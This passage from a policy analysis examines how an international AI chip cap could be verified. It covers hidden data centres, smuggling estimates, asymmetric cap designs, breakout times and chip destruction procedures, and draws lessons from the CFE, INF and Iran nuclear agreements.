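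Relying on a few companies also gives them influence over the count, and they would lose money under a strict limit. Their engineers would know better than any inspector which chips still worked, and their lawyers would argue over what counts as an AI chip or a retired one. A 1% error in the hyperscalers' declarations, deliberate or not, would amount to 143,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the computing power Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners. Inspectors can limit this influence by collecting figures from businesses with different interests, such as foundries and electricity suppliers.

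Ownership may also become less concentrated. Nvidia said its sales in the quarter ending in January 2026 grew fastest among customers other than the hyperscalers. Google used to own all of its chips, but Epoch AI expects Anthropic to buy between 10 and 20% of those produced in 2026. An audit would be little harder with one more large buyer such as Anthropic, but a few hundred small buyers would complicate it.

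### Three tasks, and the one most likely to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks for inspectors: preventing the misuse of chips at monitored sites, making sure that all new chips go to such sites, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a violation requires.

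Inside a monitored site, small violations are not much harder to prevent than large ones, because inspectors watch each chip and can cut the power to the whole building if they lose confidence. New chips are also fairly easy to track while so few factories can make them, and a secret chip factory would be larger and more conspicuous than the data centre it supplied. But a hidden data centre becomes harder to find as it shrinks, because it looks more like other buildings, so inspectors have more of them to check.

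| Size of data centre | Power needed | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | somewhere in between |
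| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, judging by a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that searches for them. It detected every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but only of the same rooftops, and they need permission to enter a country's airspace.

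Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States had 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites, which together had a capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt data centre would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. A site with its own generator might not appear in a utility's records.

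All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. A state could also split its hidden chips among sites too small for satellites to find reliably. For example, a dozen sites with 8,500 chips each would hold 102,000 in total. Training a single model across all of them would be slower than training it in one place, but methods for distributed training are improving.

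MIRI's treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about a six-hundredth of the size satellites can reliably find. To find clusters that small, inspectors would have to rely on declarations, sales records, informers and intelligence agencies. Most of this work would come at the beginning. If every new chip went straight into a monitored site, inspectors would only have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement.

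The 10-megawatt limit comes from one small study that used public images, and intelligence agencies may do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that states succeed at the other two tasks, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's work. Law, commercial secrecy and national pride could block inspections well before technical limits did.

### Evidence from smuggling

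Chip smuggling offers some evidence of how well people can hide chips from a government trying to track them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable.

The range for smuggled chips that Feith gave the Senate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimated the number in two ways. The first estimate started with the chips that had allegedly gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undiscovered cases gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year,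 which gave a median of 700,000. A weighted combination of the two has a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power.

The two methods agree fairly well, but the range is wide because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two alleged cases, involving Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the known total. One more case of that size could add more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

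Megaspeed's case shows how import records can be reconciled with inventories. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or may have an innocent explanation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Customs records show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't identify any specific chip as smuggled.

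On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export law and that the chips leaked out further down the supply chain, from "our customers' customers' customer" (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

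Huang also said that Megaspeed's chips often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and that the Nvidia staff who inspected the sites came to believe Megaspeed did not want them to look in all the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

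The testimony is relevant to anyone planning a count of chips, although it gave no new estimate of the number smuggled. Nvidia had better sales records than any government but still could not say where its products had gone. It also had a commercial reason not to look closely. Inspectors under an agreement would need the right to open every box, a right Nvidia evidently did not have.

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators Nvidia now has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that helps locate its chips. Such tools should help with chips that are running and connected, but they cannot locate a chip in a sealed box. A state that extracted the secret key a chip uses to identify itself might also be able to fake the chip's location.

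A count of smuggled chips also leaves out the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, which the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, raises in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Inspectors could find all of the rented chips where their owners declared them.

### How many chips could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that a hidden cluster could contain at most on the order of a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a named company, but further work could probably identify the owners of all but roughly a million of them.

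The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce, and the governments could find most of the rest by demanding customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Epoch AI located only 15% because it had to rely on public sources.

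The same group estimates that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, with wide uncertainty around that median. This is less than the 1.5% that the search would miss, because the 1.5% includes every chip that the governments fail to find, in any country and for any reason. A covert project would have to collect some of those chips, power them and keep its staff quiet. If it used only those chips, it would need a third of them to reach 0.5%. The group thinks a secret American project could probably divert a similar share, but has studied that case less closely.

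The same percentages amount to many more chips as the world's stock grows. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029.

| | End of 2025 | Start of 2029 in Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 million | 200 million |
| Missed by the search (1.5%) | 303,000 | 3 million |
| Chinese covert project (0.5%) | 101,000 | 1 million |

A breakout that required 12 million chip-months would take almost ten years with 101,000 chips and one year with a million. As long as production continues, inspectors have to account for a larger share of the world's chips each year to keep the hidden stock below a fixed number.

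The smuggling evidence makes 98.5% look optimistic, at least if China did not cooperate fully. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, twice the share the search is supposed to miss. To reach 98.5%, inspectors would have to find more than half of the smuggled chips even if they found every other chip, and Nvidia's customer records would often lead only to the company that diverted them. China's government may know where many of them are and could declare them. If it did not, a covert project of the median size would need less than a sixth of the smuggled chips.

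The AI Futures Project argues that its plan could tolerate a hidden project, because the declared ones would have so much more computing power. In one branch of its scenario, a covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while about 100 million are used openly for AI research. One of the plan's authors still puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the declared ones, or looks likely to, at around 20%. The danger would be greater under a treaty like MIRI's, which would halt the declared projects and so prevent them from staying ahead of a hidden one.

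## Tighter limits for the state with more chips

An asymmetric cap is a limit on computing power that requires deeper cuts or slower growth from one party than from another. The wording can be the same for both. If two states accept the same ceiling and only one is above it, that state makes all the cuts.

### Forms of cap

Suppose North has 16 million H100-equivalents and South has 1.6 million, which is closer to the real American and Chinese stocks than the earlier example was. Negotiators could limit the two states in at least five ways.

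| Form of cap | Example | North ends with | South ends with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling | 1.6 million each | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 1 to 1 |
| Unequal percentage cuts | 80% for North, 20% for South | 3.2 million | 1.28 million | 2.5 to 1 |
| Fixed ratio | 2 to 1, with South unchanged | 3.2 million | 1.6 million | 2 to 1 |
| Unequal growth | 10% a year for North and 60% for South, over six years | 28.3 million | 26.8 million | 1.06 to 1 |
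| Cap on unmonitored chips | 100,000 each outside monitored sites | 16 million | 1.6 million | 10 to 1 |

A ceiling that is the same for every country is the easiest to present as fair. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* applies one to training runs, with a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. Developers would count the operations in two ways and use the higher figure, so they could not make a run look smaller by switching number formats. The leading country would lose the most under a common ceiling, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks. A ceiling on training runs alone would still leave countries with unequal breakout times.

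A state can keep more chips after a percentage cut by exaggerating its starting count. If North's false claim of 20 million chips were accepted, an 80% cut would leave it with 4 million instead of 3.2 million. The effect of a cut also depends on whether it is measured in chips or computing power. Suppose half of North's chips were H100s and half were B300s, each with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. North could then meet a 50% cut in the number of chips by scrapping all its H100s, while losing only 29% of its computing power.

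Fixed ratios already have support in Washington, though as a way to preserve the American lead. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, propose managing exports so that the United States keeps about eight or nine times China's computing power, slightly less than its present lead. They measure computing power by counting each country's processors, weighted by effectiveness. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants exports to stop whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1.

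Limiting the ratio of chip sales is different from limiting the ratio of chips each side owns. Under a US rule of January 2026, Chinese customers may buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do, which could mean 2 million chips. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so those sales would raise Chinese-owned computing power from 1.12 million H100-equivalents to 3.12 million. Based on figures for the end of 2025, the hyperscalers' lead would fall from 13:1 to less than 5:1. A ratio also doesn't limit the total number of chips. North and South would still satisfy a 2:1 rule if they had 16 million and 8 million chips.

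With unequal growth, neither state has to destroy anything, but both breakout times get shorter. If a breakout takes 12 million chip-months, as before, each state could complete one in about two weeks after six years of such growth. Inspectors might prefer to cap growth in megawatts, because a site's power supply is easier to check than its chips. A power cap would favour the state with the more efficient chips, at present probably the United States. A 100-megawatt site that replaced its H100s with B200s would have about 76% more computing power and still comply with a freeze on megawatts.

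A cap on unmonitored chips lets each state keep its whole stock, provided that inspectors can watch most of it. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft applies to each cluster, meaning chips that share a location, work on the same task or have fast enough connections between them. A country could therefore have 10,000 separate unmonitored clusters of 15 H100s, or 150,000 chips. The draft bars governments from splitting up existing clusters to get under the limit, but new purchases would be harder to police. Such a cap slows a secret breakout but does little against an open one, in which North could expel the inspectors and use all 16 million chips.

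### Choosing what to count

The measured size of a chip shipment depends on the unit. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* warned against letting three Chinese firms receive more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips. By processing speed, each H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, so 1.3 million of them equal only about 195,000 H100s. But an H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth than an H100, so by that measure the shipment equals more than 1.3 million H100s. Under a cap on processing speed, China could fill its allowance with H20s and run far more AI systems than one would expect from the cap.

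MIRI defines an H100-equivalent by processing speed alone, using a score called Total Processing Performance:

score = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 495 trillion such steps per second with 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the score stays the same. The score does not depend on the chip's memory.

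A cap that leaves out memory can also favour the United States. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, an H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip, the 910C. If China used 910Cs and the United States used H200s to reach the same cap on processing speed, China would have about 12% less memory bandwidth. Negotiators could reduce the problem by setting separate limits for speed and memory.

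A simple limit on the number of chips would favour the United States much more. If each state had a million chips, the United States' B300s would have more than three times the computing power of China's 910Cs.

Negotiators could also cap research instead of hardware, by limiting the chip-hours each side uses to develop AI. Companies could keep serving their customers, which would make the limit easier to accept. But the United States has far more chips serving customers, and it could switch all of them to research on the day it left the agreement. Inspectors would also struggle to tell research from ordinary use, because an AI system that designs experiments for its developer uses chips in much the same way as one that writes software for a bank.

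### Hidden chips under a deep cap

Suppose North and South each hide 1.5% of their chips, the share that the AI Futures Project expects a joint search to miss. North then has 240,000 hidden chips and South has 24,000. After the cuts, the ratio between them is

ratio = (cap + North's hidden chips) ÷ (cap + South's hidden chips)

If each state may keep a million declared chips, North has 1.24 million in total, counting hidden chips, and South has 1.024 million, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. If the cap is 100,000, the totals are 340,000 and 124,000, or about 2.7 to 1. If neither may keep any declared chips, only the hidden ones are left, and the ratio returns to 10 to 1, the imbalance the agreement was meant to remove.

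South might hide a larger share, especially if it is the more secretive state. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, so a hidden share of 30% is conceivable if the government declared almost none of them. The next table keeps North's hidden stock at 240,000.

| Declared chips allowed to each | South hides 1.5% | South hides 15% | South hides 30% |
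|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | North leads 1.2 to 1 | Equal | South leads 1.2 to 1 |
| 100,000 | North leads 2.7 to 1 | Equal | South leads 1.7 to 1 |
| None | North leads 10 to 1 | Equal | South leads 2 to 1 |

South has a tenth of North's chips, so it has to hide a share ten times as large to match North's hidden stock. North would not know which column of the table described its situation. If each side has a million declared chips, this uncertainty matters little, because neither can be far ahead. If they have no declared chips, North could be ten times as strong as South or half as strong. Both governments would have reason to hide more chips in case the other had.

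Deep caps lengthen an open breakout. North would need about 10 months under the cap of a million chips, 35 months under the cap of 100,000 and 50 months with only its hidden chips. In a secret breakout, the cap makes no difference if inspectors watch every declared chip, because North then has to rely on its 240,000 hidden ones and needs 50 months.

The cap affects how South could respond. A crash programme would take South about a year with a million declared chips, but more than 40 years with only its 24,000 hidden chips. Without the declared chips, South would therefore have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or force, which makes hidden chips decisive under a very deep cap. Under Plan A, which keeps the declared chips running, a state with 1.5% of its chips hidden would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten.

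Negotiators could therefore set the ceiling at several times the largest hidden stock they consider plausible. If the ceiling were four times that stock, a state that hid that many chips would have at most 1.25 times as many as a state that hid none. For a hidden stock of 480,000 chips, the ceiling would be 1.92 million, and an open breakout with that many chips would take only about six months. Unless negotiators can improve the search for hidden chips, they have to choose between protection against those chips and against an open breakout.

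### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

The best historical test of a common ceiling with unequal cuts is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). In November 1990 the 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact agreed to limit five kinds of weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

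The Warsaw Pact had about 2.7 times as much of this equipment as NATO before the talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that the Pact would have to destroy more than 34,600 weapons, over 30% of its stock, and that NATO would have to destroy about 3,700, or 6%, not counting weapons it had inherited from East Germany. The office's memorandum was printed with *Some Reasonable and Decent Fences*, a statement by Woolsey, the chief American negotiator.

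Another rule limited any single country to roughly a third of the two alliances' combined total. It did not name the Soviet Union, but no other country was large enough to be affected. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) calculates that the rule would leave Soviet forces about a third smaller than NATO's. An AI agreement could similarly bar any country from hosting more than a third of the world's AI computing power. This would bind only the United States, which hosts about 75%.

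#### Counting and inspection

Earlier talks on troop numbers had failed after 16 years, largely because the alliances could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact had. The new talks focused on equipment, but the two sides still argued about what to count. Before the talks, the Pact said that the alliances were already equal. American officials replied that the Pact had counted navies and US forces with missions outside Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*.

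Negotiators took months even to agree on a definition of "tank". NATO first proposed a minimum weight of 26 tonnes and then 20, while the Warsaw Pact wanted 16. They settled on 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 millimetres, which covered some light tanks that a higher minimum weight would have excluded.

Counting weapons also ignored their quality. The Budget Office tried to correct for this by scoring each weapon model, much as analysts convert AI chips into H100-equivalents. By these scores, the Pact's ground forces in central Europe had an advantage of about 1.5 to 1 in 1988. This ratio is only loosely comparable with the 2.7 to 1 figure, which covers a larger area and more kinds of weapons, but the choice of unit did affect how large the imbalance looked.

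Each country declared its equipment and the military units and sites that held it. Inspectors could visit a number of places equal to 20% of the declared total in the first 120 days, 10% a year during three years of reductions, 20% in the next 120 days and 15% a year after that. The host could not refuse to let them watch any weapon being destroyed. A country could turn inspectors away from an undeclared site, but had to provide reasonable assurance that the site contained no weapons covered by the limits.

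Most countries cut up their surplus tanks with torches at points listed in the treaty, while Poland crushed many of its own with an eight-ton wrecking ball. By November 1995 both groups of states were below their ceilings, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States destroyed only about 640 old tanks. It met most of its obligation by giving 1,994 newer ones to Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. The treaty allowed this because NATO's total did not rise.

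#### Moved and relabelled weapons

The Soviet Union avoided having to destroy many of its weapons by moving them out of the treaty area before it signed. Lowenthal (1992), in *The CFE Treaty*, reports Soviet figures of about 21,000 tanks, at least 18,000 artillery pieces and nearly 16,000 armoured vehicles sent east of the Urals. The number of Soviet weapons due for destruction or conversion fell from 74,000 in January 1990 to 18,840. Moving the weapons was legal, and the Soviet Union had political reasons for withdrawing from Eastern Europe anyway. It later promised to eliminate at least 14,500 of the weapons it had moved.

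The transfers also made the weapons harder to count. Some NATO officials thought the Soviet Union had omitted up to 40,000 weapons from its declaration. Three months later, revised American estimates were within about 3,000 of the Soviet figures, according to the Budget Office memorandum.

The Soviet Union caused a more serious dispute, over fewer weapons, when it assigned three divisions to its navy and argued that the CFE treaty did not cover them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* puts the undeclared total at about 5,500 weapons, of which 3,738 belonged to naval infantry and coastal defence. President Bush withheld the treaty from the Senate until June 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to additional cuts equal to the number of weapons in its naval units. The Senate approved the treaty that November.

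#### The end of the treaty

The ceilings were designed for two stable alliances, and one of them dissolved in 1991. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO, the alliance's tank entitlement rose from 20,000 to 22,664, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Entitlements, Holdings and Proposed National Ceilings (NCs)* (2000). The increase had little practical effect because the enlarged alliance had only 16,540 tanks, but a balance between two blocs no longer made much sense.

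According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the parties relaxed some regional limits in 1996 and later negotiated a revised treaty to account for the end of the Warsaw Pact. NATO countries refused to ratify the revision while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended their own participation.

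The CFE Treaty achieved most of its cuts and lasted for years after the balance of power had changed, but it is weaker evidence that a confident leading state would accept tighter limits than its rival. *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, says the outcome would have been inconceivable had the Cold War not been close to its end. The Soviet Union was already withdrawing its forces, whereas the United States is still adding chips.

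### Checking a cap on chips

Chips are easier to move than tanks, and their owners would have months to do so while governments negotiated. Negotiators could make evasion harder by counting chips as of a date before the talks began. Sales and production records would help inspectors trace chips moved after that date. The agreement would also have to cover chips held by military and intelligence agencies, or a government could reassign chips to them, as the Soviet Union did with its three divisions.

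A ceiling requires less information than a ratio. After the cuts, inspectors only have to confirm that each state is below the ceiling, whereas under a ratio every error in one state's count changes how much the other may keep. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite two estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025: 200,000 from the Trump administration and about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. If all the disputed chips were 910Cs, the difference would be about 450,000 H100-equivalents, which under a 10-to-1 rule would change the American allowance by about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Phillips-Robins and Tan also warn that a mistake in an annual estimate would have effects for years, because the chips allowed by mistake would keep working.

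Inspectors would need an agreed table for converting quantities of one chip into equivalent quantities of another, updated for each new chip model. Each government would want its own chips to count for less. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that peak speed also exaggerates the value of many small processors, because delays and limited memory make them less useful together. A state that had to count its gaming cards at peak speed would use up part of its allowance on hardware of little use in a breakout.

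Upgrades weaken any cap that counts chips or megawatts. The CFE treaty allowed countries to modernise their weapons and did not monitor factories. The United States had wanted inspectors at the factory gates, but Lowenthal reports that its allies feared exposing commercial secrets. Under a cap in H100-equivalents, a state that installed a faster chip would have to give up several slower ones. Inspectors would still have to track the old chips until they were destroyed or installed at another declared site. Better software and faster connections between chips would raise a site's useful output without changing its count in H100-equivalents.

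Chips rented abroad are the hardest to assign to a state. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents outside China. If a cap of one million covered only chips inside each state's borders, China could use about two million, and the United States could move its surplus chips to allied countries.

American export policy has faced the same problem. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* describes rules meant to keep China from acquiring chips or using them remotely. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) examines a rule that set different caps for different countries and required American cloud companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

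The CFE treaty capped whole alliances, so American tanks sent to Turkey still counted towards NATO's total. A similar cap would work for chips in Japan or Britain, but less well for those in Malaysia, which belongs to neither side and may host an American company's chips for a Chinese customer. Negotiators could count such chips towards both the American and Chinese limits, because the American government might order the company to cut off the customer, but the customer can use the chips until then.

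## Retiring and destroying chips

Under a cap, the state with more chips is left with a surplus. It can switch those chips off, restrict them to permitted work, lock them in a warehouse, disable them or shred them. Each option lengthens the state's breakout time only by as long as the state would need to recover or replace the chips.

### Five ways to retire a chip

An owner who powers off a data centre leaves everything in place and could restart it within hours or days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require owners to power off chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off.

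Conversion keeps the chips running under restrictions. MIRI's draft suggests slowing the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference does. The owner could reverse this by reinstalling the fast cables, perhaps in a few weeks at a large site. Converted chips could also still run AIs that do research, so conversion does little to prevent a breakout that depends on research.

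To use chips in sealed storage, an owner has to fetch, reinstall and test them. That might take a couple of months if the data centre is still standing. If not, the owner needs a new one, and the fastest recent project took about four months.

Some ways of disabling chips are more permanent than others. A remote lock lasts until someone with the key, or a hacker, opens it. Blowing fuses inside the processor could be as permanent as shredding it, but inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer's account of what the fuses do. Only physical destruction forces the owner to obtain new chips.

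While a state waits for its retired chips, it can start the breakout with the rest. Its breakout time is therefore

breakout time = original breakout time + share of chips retired × time needed to bring them back

up to the time it would take with the remaining chips alone. Suppose North retires 3 million of its 4 million chips, and a breakout takes 12 million chip-months. North's original breakout time is three months, and each month of delay adds about three weeks. Nobody seems to have measured how long these reversals take, so the times below are assumptions. The margins allow two months for detection and four for response.

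| Method | Time to reverse | North's breakout time | North's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powering off | 1 day | 3 months | −3 months |
| Conversion with slower cables | 2 weeks | 3.4 months | −2.6 months |
| Sealed storage, data centre intact | 2 months | 4.5 months | −1.5 months |
| Sealed storage, data centre dismantled | 6 months | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Disabling | Minutes to never | 3 to 12 months | −3 to 6 months |
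| Destruction, with no new chips | Never | 12 months | 6 months |

Storage looks better if inspectors live at the warehouse, because they would notice a broken seal the same day. When detection time is close to zero, the margin for chips stored near an intact data centre rises from −1.5 to 0.5 months. In this example, quick detection adds more to the margin than the delay from storage does.

The figure for destruction depends on keeping North from replacing the chips. If North could obtain 1.4 million H100-equivalents a month, roughly the estimated American supply in 2026, it could break out about three and a half months after shredding the 3 million chips. MIRI's researchers think rebuilding might take a decade or more if states also dismantled the supply chain.

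### Witnessing the destruction

Inspectors would start from a declared inventory. MIRI's draft gives each state 120 days to register the location, type and quantity of its chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and requires an update every 90 days. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly named each warship that its members had to scrap. States would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, which would allow inspectors to travel with them.

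The next step is to verify that the crates contain the listed chips. Labels are poor evidence, as the alleged smuggling scheme at Super Micro suggests. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes surveillance footage, cited in the indictment, of a man loosening a serial-number sticker with a hair dryer so he could put it on a dummy. An owner could try to keep the real chips by putting their labels on dummies and having those shredded instead.

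Inspectors could guard against this by testing each server before anyone takes it apart. They would read the identity number stored in each processor and run a timed calculation that only a working chip of that model could finish fast enough. If testing an eight-chip server took ten minutes, 100 test benches running day and night could check 3 million chips in about 26 days. Inspectors would then have to watch the tested servers until they reached the shredder.

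Broken chips would fail such a test, so they need a separate rule. MIRI's draft counts them as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction, so a state could not report 100,000 chips as broken and then hide them. Broken chips would be a bigger problem under an agreement that required a set number of chips to be destroyed, because owners could fill the quota with them.

Workers would then remove the processors and memory from the servers. In an H100 they share one package, so workers can shred them together. Destroying the memory matters because a state short of it might try to salvage it for new chips. MIRI's draft bans salvaging or reselling parts without permission. Owners would probably want to keep the power supplies, cooling and network equipment, but keeping these would make it quicker to rebuild.

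The fragments of a destroyed chip have to be too small to reuse. An H100's processor is nearly three centimetres across and its memory stacks are about one centimetre across, so two-millimetre pieces should be small enough. Inspectors could weigh the fragments and compare the total with the weight of the chip packages before destruction.

Finally, both sides would sign a record listing every identity number, and each government would keep a copy. If inspectors later found a listed number in a working server, they would have proof of fraud. The process should expose few commercial secrets. The chips' main memory loses its contents without power, owners could remove the disks first, and inspectors would not need to see what the chips had been used for.

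Even a perfect record of destruction proves only that the recorded chips are gone. Others could still be hidden, and hidden chips matter more as the declared stock shrinks.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar procedure for missiles. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Although both sides accepted the same limit, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles by May 1991 and the United States 846, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

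The treaty's rules, set out in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, required each side to give 30 days' notice of the number and type of missiles it would destroy and where. Immediately before the destruction, an inspector from the other side confirmed the type and number, and could look inside the launch canisters. Crews blew up or burned most of the ballistic missiles and cut cruise missiles in two lengthwise. They cut launchers at places other than the assembly joints, so that nobody could simply bolt the halves back together. An official from each side then confirmed the result in writing. The United States sent 129 teams to watch Soviet missiles being destroyed.

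The owner could remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before a missile reached the site. The treaty therefore eliminated the missiles but left both countries with some of their most valuable parts. An agreement on chips would have the same weakness if owners could keep the chips' memory.

Verification involved more than witnessing destruction. Each government vouched only for its own data, so inspectors first checked the declared missiles and sites and later returned at short notice. The United States could also monitor the gates of a Soviet missile factory for up to 13 years. The short-notice inspections covered only declared and formerly declared sites, so each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to find missiles elsewhere. A chip is much easier to hide than an SS-20, the main Soviet missile, which travelled in a canister more than 19 metres long.

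Some missiles remained outside the two countries' declared stocks. Bulgaria, a former Soviet ally, destroyed its own in 2002 with American funding, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a new missile that broke the ban. Destroying the old missiles had worked, but it could not stop a country from building new ones.

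### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran retired most of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without destroying them. Under a July 2015 deal with six world powers, it agreed to cut the number installed from about 19,000 to 6,104 and to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of those. The other 13,000 or so went into storage at the Natanz enrichment plant under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Iran could take them out only to replace broken centrifuges.

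Iran also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and it shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia in December 2015. The Obama administration estimated that these steps lengthened Iran's breakout time (in this case, the time needed to make enough uranium for one bomb) from two or three months to at least a year.

By proportion, removing two-thirds of the centrifuges would have tripled the breakout time, to between six and nine months. Shipping enriched uranium abroad probably accounted for much of the remaining increase, because centrifuges had already done part of the work needed for a weapon. Chips have likewise already done the work of training an existing AI model, but shipping the model abroad would achieve nothing because its owner could keep a copy. A state that destroyed most of its chips would still have all its models and algorithms.

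The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. By early 2023 an American official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Iran had enriched its uranium further and installed newer, faster centrifuges, so keeping the old ones under seal could not have prevented such a short breakout time.

Barnett and Scher ask how a halt to AI development could survive short-term changes in domestic politics better than the Iran deal did. Destroying chips is one answer, because a new government could not restore them. But because destruction is irreversible, a government that distrusts its rival may prefer to store its chips so that it can use them again if the deal fails. Stored chips would be much less useful as a fallback if factories kept making better ones.

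### Cost and compensation

Most AI chips belong to private companies that make money from them, whereas missiles and centrifuges belonged to governments and earned little or nothing. Judging by CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, a million H100-equivalents would bring in at least $6 billion a year.

According to MIRI's draft, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. In the earlier example of unequal cuts, North gave up 80% of its 16 million chips and South gave up 20% of its 1.6 million. At that price, North would lose chips worth about $400 billion and South would lose chips worth about $10 billion. The hardware would probably be worth less, because many of the chips would be several years old and newer models offer more computing power for the money. These figures leave out the income the chips would have earned.

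The US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays compensation. MIRI's researchers mention this power as a way to centralise chips, and Congress could presumably use it to pay for destroying them too. Congress would have to decide which day's prices to base compensation on, since announcing a deal could make chips almost worthless.

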